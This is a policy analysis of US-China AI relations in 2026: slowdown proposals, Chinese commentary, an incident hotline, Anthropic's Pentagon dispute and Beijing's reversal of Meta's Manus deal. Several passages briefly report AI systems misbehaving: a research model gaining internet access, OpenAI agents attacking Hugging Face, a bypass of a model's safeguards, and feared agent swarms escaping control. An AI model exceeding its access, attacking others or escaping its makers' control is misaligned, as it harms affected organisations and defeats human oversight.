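| 100% | 50% | 18 months |

American companies lose their lead if they alone slow down, so anyone who wants them to slow down and stay ahead has to slow China too. The chip controls are therefore consistent with a sincere concern about safety, but also with wanting only to hold China back. The slowdown at home distinguishes the two motives, because someone who cared only about the lead would restrict China without slowing American companies.

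The difference in motive matters little to Beijing in practice. China works at half its normal pace whether or not American companies slow down. Even an agreement that slowed both sides equally would preserve the American lead, which gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust the cooperative part of the proposal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

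On 16 September, Qi claimed in the Global Times that the companies and the officials who opposed them shared one aim. One expert in the article, Ma Jihua, said officials wanted to uphold American hegemony and companies were using talk of a slowdown to pressure China. Another, Li Yong, thought both groups saw AI competition as the key to whether American hegemony could continue.

There was some truth in this, since Amodei, Trump and Bessent all wanted America to stay ahead. But they disagreed about whether companies should slow down, and the administration was licensing H200 chip sales to China, which Amodei wanted stopped. If Washington and Anthropic had been carrying out a common plan, the president would have had little reason to call its central argument a conspiracy. Qi's experts inferred a shared strategy from a shared preference, which is the kind of inference about a rival's unity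 that Jervis warned against.

### Whether the companies meant it

Two days later Global Times published a longer attack on the companies' sincerity, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). It cited reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that a call for restraint would let Anthropic present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers.

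Americans were making similar arguments. Global Times quoted David Sacks, the technology adviser who opposes heavy AI regulation, calling the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. People's Daily quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei wanted to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. People in both countries were therefore suspicious of the companies, and someone could understand how America works and still share that suspicion.

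The timing of the share sale is weak evidence of a commercial motive. The essay also followed Coxon's departure by a few days and the petition by about six weeks, and any of the three could have influenced when Amodei published it. Global Times also cited OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as a sign of hypocrisy, but that release came in early September, before Altman endorsed the essay.

Anthropic's spending is harder to dismiss. The newspaper reported that the company had recently committed more than $180 billion to computing power, on top of paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. Computing power also runs finished models for customers, so a company could need a great deal of it while improving its models more slowly. But the newspaper cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. The only step Anthropic had taken alone was to admit evaluators, which committed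 it to inspection but not to a slower pace.

That commitment was still a modest costly signal. Outsiders with the same access as employees can find and report embarrassing problems, and Anthropic would have to keep accepting this for as long as they stayed. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them. Like Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude, the signal showed something about the company's intentions but very little about Washington's.

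### The Security Council session

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules for it.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Amodei's and Altman's proposals. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global system of alerts. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

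Altman added that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. The company was in the middle of a pause that day, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* disclosed in November. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. The pause contradicts Ma's prediction in the Global Times article that no company would actually slow down, although eleven days after a security failure is much less than the sustained slowdown Amodei had in mind.

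Others at the session agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about the remedy. Pakistan, a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in July, warned countries not to use safety as a pretext for denying technology to others. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thought that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

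Delangue was the victim of the incident that had helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, yet his experience supported Beijing's case for open models. The session gave Chinese diplomats little reason to think that America's AI industry had a single policy. Roytburg adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not support the call for a slowdown either.

### The summit and the incident channel

On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, would be a big topic. But he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi did not commit China to any particular limit, but he did not defend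 leaving things as they were either.

China's commerce ministry announced that day that the Chinese and US governments had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the single meeting in Geneva in 2024. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier in the week, and said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In November Amodei praised the White House for its steps to establish an incident hotline with China.

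Roytburg sees a mismatch between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. There was one, since Trump had given the public no hint that his Treasury secretary was negotiating a new channel with China. But it was smaller than it looks, because Trump could approve a hotline between the two governments and still reject a slowdown. A hotline does not limit what any company may build, and it is not a global scheme for controlling AI.

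The hotline also partly answers Lee's question about cooperation. Both governments would suffer if a swarm of AI agents escaped its makers' control, so each has a reason to warn the other even while they compete over chips. Even cheap talk can be informative on a subject like this.

But the governments may not know enough to use the channel well. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face begins inside a company, and a government can report only what it has learned. If the company hides a failure or discovers it late, the other country may interpret that government's silence or late warning as deliberate concealment. Amodei's evaluators would help, because one of their tasks is to report incidents.

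### Which statements predicted the outcome

An observer trying to forecast the summit could have followed three American channels. It would be unfair to judge the companies as forecasters, because they were making requests, but a foreign ministry still had to decide how much weight to give those requests.

| Channel | Main message before the summit | What an observer might have expected | What happened |
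|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Slow down and share reports of incidents | A slower pace and cooperation with China | Only the incident channel |
| Presidential statements | Keep winning and change nothing | No new arrangement | No slowdown, but an incident channel |
| Treasury diplomacy | Stay ahead and talk to China | Limited talks that left the race alone | An incident channel and no slowdown |

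The Treasury was the best guide to US intentions. Bessent had argued since May that America could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and the result closely fitted that argument. Trump's posts correctly indicated that there would be no slowdown, but anyone who relied on them alone would have missed the talks. The companies were asking for incident reporting, but their speeches at the UN came after Bessent had met He, so the resemblance between their request and the result does not show that they persuaded him.

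This ranking partly reflects hindsight. In mid-September, Bessent's reported comments stressed the race, and he described the proposed incident mechanism after meeting He. The useful clue was the report that officials had scheduled talks, since arranging a meeting takes more effort than posting a message. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) struck about the right balance ten days before the summit, since its full headline also advised readers not to count the two leaders out.

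Trump at first refused to change anything, but by November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei described as advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Treasury, which had opened the talks with Beijing, also helped direct November's rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, a restriction Amodei had asked for in September.

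American policy had moved towards the combination in Amodei's essay of contact with China on safety and tighter restrictions, though without an agreed slowdown. This made the Chinese charge of containment more persuasive than it had been in September. The shift does not show that Qi's experts had reasoned well, because they had treated a public disagreement as unreal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but that does not show whether officials held another round of the AI dialogue or whether either side had used the hotline.

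### Proposals to limit capabilities

The companies also became more specific about what slowing down would involve. In November Amodei proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also still wanted to hold "the line on export controls" while the United States talked to China.

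On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions.

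Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, because this training can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

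Kaplan's objection matters even more between countries than between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can open their laboratories to the same evaluators, but Chinese officials would have to judge from outside whether American companies were keeping to a limit. If a company can become much more capable without changing the agreed number, publishing that number gives Beijing little reason to believe anyone has slowed down.

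## When governments overrule their own AI companies

In February 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. When Anthropic refused, the president barred it from federal work. In September, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about slowing AI down, but neither tried to coerce the other. The same year, China's government made Meta give up Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that Meta had already bought.

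When a company does what its government wants, outsiders can't tell whether it agrees or is just obeying. In an open conflict, they can see which side gives way. If the government tries to compel the company and fails, its control is probably weak. If it succeeds, the company's later conduct is better evidence of what the government wants.

The earlier probability model shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose an observer thinks *k*, the chance that the government decides what the company does, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. If the government tries to compel the company and fails, the observer's average estimate of *k* falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to about 0.63. The company's next launch should then raise the observer's belief that the government is competitive from 50% to 59% after a failure, but to 76% after a success.

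Public fights are a biased sample of the disputes between governments and AI companies. A government with near-total control seldom has one, because companies give in before anybody notices. A company that resists openly probably believes it can win or survive losing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch the model off. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

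In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

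Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI made possible. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

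On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. He made the designation formal on 3 March, based partly on a memo in which one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, called Anthropic hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

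Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Left the other designation in force while it heard the case |
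| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled that the measures it had blocked were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left officials free to change suppliers by lawful means. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work.

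On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

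### What outsiders could learn about Washington

The Pentagon's demand was a general policy, since Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract. Officials wanted to decide for themselves how the military uses AI, and they were willing to lose a model they admired for that control. This does not show that they planned mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because a government with no plans for either might still object to a supplier ruling them out.

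Officials' reasons for punishing Anthropic so severely are less clear. The Californian judge concluded that they wanted to make a public example of a critic, and noted that they had kept negotiating with a company they called a threat. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

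The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. If American judges who had studied its justification could not agree, a foreign analyst working from news reports should be cautious about inferring the Pentagon's motives.

Trump had firm control over his agencies in this case. Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the personnel office and several others had stopped using Claude or begun removing it. In the Megaspeed affair, by contrast, the Commerce Department reportedly stalled action he had approved three times.

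The US government had much less control over Anthropic, which kept both limits and went to court. But the episode is weaker evidence of limited control than it looks, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Excluding a supplier punishes it but still lets it decide whether to comply. Officials may have doubted that courts would uphold using the act, or decided that other companies' models were good enough.

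Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers were outside the military. In his 5 March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The wider bans were more dangerous, and Anthropic told the court that they could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the measures. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

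The courts also limited the government, but unevenly. The California judge stopped the wider bans within four weeks. The judges in Washington were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, and in April they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk". A foreign observer could conclude that American courts will protect a company from a campaign to punish it for its opinions, but may well let the Pentagon refuse to buy from it. The White House's June directive against suppliers that restrict government use pursued the same aim more broadly.

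The government may have gained more control over other companies than over Anthropic. Trade associations told the Californian court that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If companies do face that risk, one that accepts the Pentagon's terms from now on may not agree with them. Outsiders could then learn little from its support, as with the coerced opposition parties in Schultz's work.

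### How Chinese commentators read the dispute

The Atlantic Council surveyed Chinese social media and official and semi-official outlets in the first weeks of the dispute. Many writers enjoyed Anthropic's discomfort, since a company that had warned Washington about China was now a national security risk itself. One outlet saw "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". Others thought the dispute proved that the state always wins, and that no company can keep its ethical limits once its technology matters to an army. They also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when models reached certain danger thresholds.

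A launch by Anthropic reveals a great deal about what the American government wants if the state always wins, but little if Washington is chaotic. The later court rulings fit neither reading well. Anthropic won protection from the wider bans, which a state that always wins would not have allowed, but the Pentagon also got rid of a supplier whose terms it disliked.

Several commentators argued that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by invoking national security to win contracts and favourable rules. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The commentators reasoned that if AI is that dangerous, the state has a strong claim to control it. The researcher Gao Lingyun concluded that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

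Hegseth's threat to declare Claude essential was plausible partly because Anthropic had worked hard to make it essential. In his refusal, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

But the argument doesn't explain why the government broke with Anthropic in particular. OpenAI had also presented AI to Washington as a contest with China, yet it announced a deal with the Pentagon at around the time of the break. The difference was that OpenAI could reach terms with the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't. Hegseth's January order would have applied to Anthropic even if Amodei had never mentioned China.

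Washington has long warned that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its military and intelligence services. Chinese analysts also turned this criticism on the United States, asking why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon can demand unrestricted access to it. The comparison is fair about the demand itself, but Anthropic publicly refused, sued the government and won part of its case, so the demand alone is a poor measure of the Pentagon's power.

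The Atlantic Council cautions that this commentary shows how China's political apparatus wants the Chinese public to see the dispute. Beijing benefits if American AI policy looks chaotic and American military AI looks frightening.

### Beijing and the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. A few months later it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). American rules had helped push the company out of China before Beijing took any public action.

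Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation soon afterwards, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

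Beijing's stated reason was national security. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) notes that Manus told its users it was complying with rules "in specific parts of the world" without saying which rules. Beijing claimed authority over a company that had moved to Singapore and a sale that had already closed. The state newspaper China Daily, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), called the result a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal.

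Meta complied, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data users had created since the purchase. Its founders were back in charge by September. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) describes Manus's ownership as unresolved, with talk of the Chinese technology company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

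Much of the business coverage treated the order as a commercial risk. A Tech Startups article, summarised by China Money Network, called the affair a cautionary tale for cross-border deals. American analysts often interpret Beijing's interventions more broadly. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, they see such steering as evidence that China's private AI laboratories are "already nationalized in all but name".

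The history of Manus does not fit that description well, because a nationalised company could not have closed its Chinese offices, taken American money and sold itself to Meta. Beijing had strong control over the final outcome, but it stepped in only after the founders had made these decisions. Either officials did not object to the move to Singapore, or they did not see its importance until an American buyer appeared.

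The order is good evidence that Beijing wants to keep AI talent and technology away from American companies. The founders and investors had agreed to the sale and Meta thought it lawful, so the decision to reverse it was the government's own. Although Beijing issued the order shortly before Trump's visit in May, it was probably not a bargaining chip, since Meta was still carrying it out in August. Washington lifted its restriction on Nvidia's H20, which was a bargaining chip, within three months.

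An observer could learn much less about whether Beijing is racing to build frontier AI. Manus sold a product that carries out tasks for its users, and a government interested only in spreading useful AI through the economy would also have wanted to keep such a company.

Meta and Manus both obeyed Beijing's order although neither had its headquarters in mainland China, so Beijing must have had some leverage that incorporation abroad did not remove. No court stopped the order. The likelier limit on Beijing is that founders and researchers may leave China earlier if they expect the state to block a foreign sale later. The Cairo Review describes a related problem for Beijing, which can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but needs talented engineers with enough freedom to experiment. This limit would work slowly, and outsiders might not see it for years.

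The successful order also changes what observers can infer from later deals. Before December 2025, observers could have inferred almost nothing about the Chinese government from Tencent buying a large stake in Manus. Now such a purchase would suggest at least that officials were content with the new owner. If another American company buys a startup with Chinese founders and Beijing does nothing, its inaction will be more informative than before, because Beijing has shown it can reverse such a sale.

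### How far control on one issue carries over to another

A government may win one fight with a company and have no power in the next. Washington's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how much the result can vary.

| Issue | What the government wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Anthropic to remove two limits | Refused and sued |
| Mythos | Help with cybersecurity | Offered access and resources voluntarily |
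| Fable 5 | A temporary restriction on access | Restricted access but disputed the need |
| Ownership of Manus | Meta to give the company up | Undid the purchase |

Anthropic began briefing officials on its Mythos model while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In April, during the litigation, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. It says that Chinese analysts take this work, together with the Pentagon dispute, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. But Anthropic resisted the Pentagon and appears to have cooperated willingly with the NSA, so the NSA work is better evidence of shared aims than of government control.

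Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for the general public, is the most relevant case for interpreting product launches. Officials believed, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business, that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and they ordered a temporary restriction on access. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. According to the Cairo Review, officials and companies improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it.

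Fable 5 showed that Washington could hold back an Anthropic model on security grounds, although the March injunction might have suggested that it could not control the company. The government's later tolerance of a similarly powerful model is therefore better evidence of its wishes than it would have been before. This applies mainly to models with dangerous abilities, because officials would find it much harder to justify blocking an ordinary chatbot.

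The objection is equally strong in China's case. The NDRC's success with Manus is poor evidence that officials could choose DeepSeek's research topics or the date of its next release. Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips had already shown its influence over purchases, and the Manus case adds little to that.

One case of government control is evidence about later cases if the government could use the same power again. The Pentagon used its power as a customer, which can back any demand, but only against companies that want its business or that of its contractors. The NDRC used its authority over foreign ownership. Any AI company with Chinese founders that hopes for an American buyer should now expect the same treatment, but that authority poses little risk to a company that publishes a model and never seeks foreign owners.

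## Why Chinese and American firms are judged differently

Both governments intervene in AI companies' business. In 2026 Washington punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, and Beijing made Meta give up Manus. Yet American officials tend to treat Chinese companies as arms of the state and American ones as private businesses, while Chinese commentators often do the reverse. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a Chinese company has fewer ways to resist its government. But that is a better reason to worry about what Beijing could make a company do than to think it was behind a particular launch.

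### Evidence of a double standard

In 2018 US Senator John Cornyn told a hearing that there was "no real difference" between state-owned and "private" Chinese companies in the security risk they posed to American partners. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) quotes him alongside a federal prosecutor who said that anyone collaborating with a Chinese university or business was giving the technology to the Chinese government.

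The same habit appears in much milder discussions. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman contrasts "U.S. labs" pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "the Chinese government, in partnership with the labs there" pursuing practical uses. This describes Beijing's policy fairly well but DeepSeek less well, since a hedge fund paid for its early work and its founder's main goal is AGI.

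Chinese experts have reasoned about American companies in a similar way. After Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes in 2013, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering warned that Cisco had supplied nearly 80% of the equipment in China's backbone network, making it easier for the United States to monitor. American officials were making much the same argument about Huawei. But five of the seven Chinese pieces on Anthropic compared earlier distinguished the company from the US government.

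There is little systematic evidence. For American Compass' AI and China Survey (2026), the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 registered American voters in May which of two views was closer to their own. Seventy percent chose the view that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. The other 30% chose the view that the companies are separate from the military and that Americans can safely do business with them. Sixty-four percent of Democrats and 76% of Republicans chose the first view.

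Respondents had no "not sure" option, and American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China. More importantly, YouGov did not ask whether American companies were separate from the Pentagon, so the survey covers only half of the comparison. The survey was also about the risks of trade, and a voter could think the party controls companies in general without thinking it chooses when they release models.

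A German survey experiment on corporate takeovers came closer to a fair test. Respondents were 20 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese offer than an otherwise identical American one, and political concerns seemed to matter more than concerns about jobs. To run a fair test for AI, researchers would need to describe the same launch and the same government ties to Chinese and American respondents, change only the company's nationality, and ask how likely it was that the government had been involved. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

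### What each government can do

Both governments have lasting links to their AI companies. The table compares what those links allow with what the public knows about their use.

| Link | What it allows | Known use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law (2017) | Officials can demand help with intelligence work, and companies must keep it secret | No confirmed order to DeepSeek or its Chinese competitors |
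| China: party cells | Party members organise inside a company | Probably widespread, as in other private companies |
| China: golden shares | A tiny stake brings special rights, such as a veto over content | A 1% stake in ByteDance |
| China: state funds | The state supplies capital and becomes a shareholder | DeepSeek's funding round of October 2026 |
| US: Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can put government orders first, finance production and demand information | Compulsory reports on powerful models from 2023, and a threat against Anthropic |
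| US: surveillance law | Agencies can compel companies to hand over users' data, sometimes in secret | OpenAI publishes counts of government requests |
| US: defence contracts | The Pentagon can set terms and drop suppliers | Awards to four AI companies, then the ban on Anthropic |
| US: government shareholdings | Rights vary from deal to deal | A stake in OpenAI was under discussion in July 2026 |
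| US: movement of staff | People carry contacts and loyalties in both directions | A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |

Article 7 of China's intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist in and cooperate in" intelligence work. Pearson and colleagues list it among eight laws from 2014 to 2021 that gave companies security duties. The law also requires secrecy, so the lack of a confirmed order to an AI company is weak evidence that none exists. But because the law concerns intelligence, an official could use it to demand a chatbot's user records far more easily than to choose the next model's release date.

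American agencies have some comparable powers. A 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, known as Section 702, let them compel American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, legal demands for data also apply to what American companies store in other countries. Companies can challenge these demands in court, which is a real difference from China, although the court that oversees Section 702 mostly works in secret. Foreign customers have little reason to be reassured by this, since the law protects foreigners abroad much less than Americans.

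A Communist Party cell is weak evidence that the state controls a Chinese company, although observers often cite it. By 2018, 73% of China's non-state companies had one. Suppose every state-directed company has a cell and 73% of the others do too. An observer who thought a company had a 50% chance of being state-directed should then raise that estimate to only 58% after finding a cell. Pearson and colleagues report that owners fear the cells will interfere in management, so what a cell does may be more informative than its existence.

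A government can also have more control over a firm than the size of its shareholding suggests. In 2016 the state newspaper People's Daily bought 1% of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content. The Daily Economy's *Is This Even Capitalism Anymore?* compares Beijing's golden share in ByteDance with the one Washington took in US Steel, which lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters.

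*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that Washington's 9.9% stake made it Intel's largest single shareholder. But Washington took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* concludes that taxpayers accepted the risk without getting control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025) disagrees about the wider pattern, arguing that the government has significant leverage over companies in which it owns little. Both can be right, because a president can use tariffs and export licences to put pressure on a company without voting the government's shares.

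The US government has used the Defense Production Act on AI companies as a group. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The reports gave officials information but no power to approve or forbid a model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration has used the act more aggressively outside AI, for example to invest $400 million in the rare-earths company MP Materials. The company warned its investors that this use was "unconventional" and might not survive a legal challenge.

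The US government may also soon own part of the leading AI companies. In June 2026 Trump spoke favourably of making the public partners in the AI boom (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By early July Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). In mid-July the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) still described the stake as a possibility. The proposal came at least partly from OpenAI, so it looks more like a company seeking official goodwill than a government taking charge.

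Americans might find the links between their own AI firms and government more alarming if they saw the same links in China. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. If the Chinese army had commissioned a senior DeepSeek employee, many people in Washington would probably have treated it as proof that the state controlled the company.

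### Party-state capitalism and the security spiral

Pearson and colleagues explain Western suspicion of Chinese companies as part of a security dilemma. They argue that China has moved from ordinary state capitalism, which mainly served growth, to "party-state capitalism", which puts political control and the management of risk first. The party expanded its presence inside private companies and punished business leaders who crossed political lines. In their account, the spiral has four steps:

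1. The 2008 financial crisis, unrest at home and Snowden's revelations made China's leaders feel insecure, so they tightened their hold on companies.
2. Foreign governments could no longer tell where the state ended and a company began, and feared that Beijing would use companies as weapons.
3. They restricted Chinese investment and excluded Chinese suppliers.
4. Beijing pushed harder for self-reliance and drew companies closer, while its rivals involved their own companies more in security work.

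The United States gradually tightened its limits on Chinese investment in the semiconductor industry. In 2015 American officials let Chinese investment funds buy two American chip designers. A year later President Obama blocked the sale of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, and the Treasury cited the involvement of a fund backed by the Chinese government. In 2018 Congress extended security reviews to small foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and Chinese investment in American technology fell almost to zero. That year Xi Jinping said it was not a bad thing that China had to rely on itself.

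This timing is suggestive, but Chinese companies were also becoming more capable. Huawei was a much stronger competitor in 2018 than in 2012, when a House committee first recommended keeping it out of American networks. Fear of Chinese technology would therefore have led to much the same sequence of events as fear of party control. Pearson and colleagues reply that theories of great-power rivalry do not predict that companies would be the main targets, and that lobbying cannot explain the restrictions because American business mostly opposed them. Neither reply shows which fear was behind the restrictions, because a government afraid of Chinese technology would also restrict the companies that make it.

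### Whether the United States has entered the same spiral

Pearson and colleagues had already seen signs of the fourth step in Washington. A State Department adviser complained of "being backed into a more intrusive set of government policies" by China's national champions. The US government has since gone much further. According to Klaassen, by November 2026 it had bought stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* says the administration justifies such interventions by citing national security and competition with China.

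Rivalry with China is only one motive. The Council on Foreign Relations emphasises that this administration also expects to make money from the companies it supports. A president who likes deals might have bought part of Intel even without a Chinese rival.

CEPA's *US Explores State Capitalism* points out that earlier American stakes, such as the one in General Motors after 2008, were explicitly temporary, while China built its industrial power on pervasive state ownership. The contrast is fair for past stakes but applies less to the new ones, which Klaassen describes as having no exit strategy.

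Foreigners have begun to suspect American companies too. Edelman reports that Europeans at the Munich Security Conference worried that Washington might cut off American AI models their businesses depended on. The Atlantic Council asks how long American companies can keep advertising their independence if security agencies intervene.

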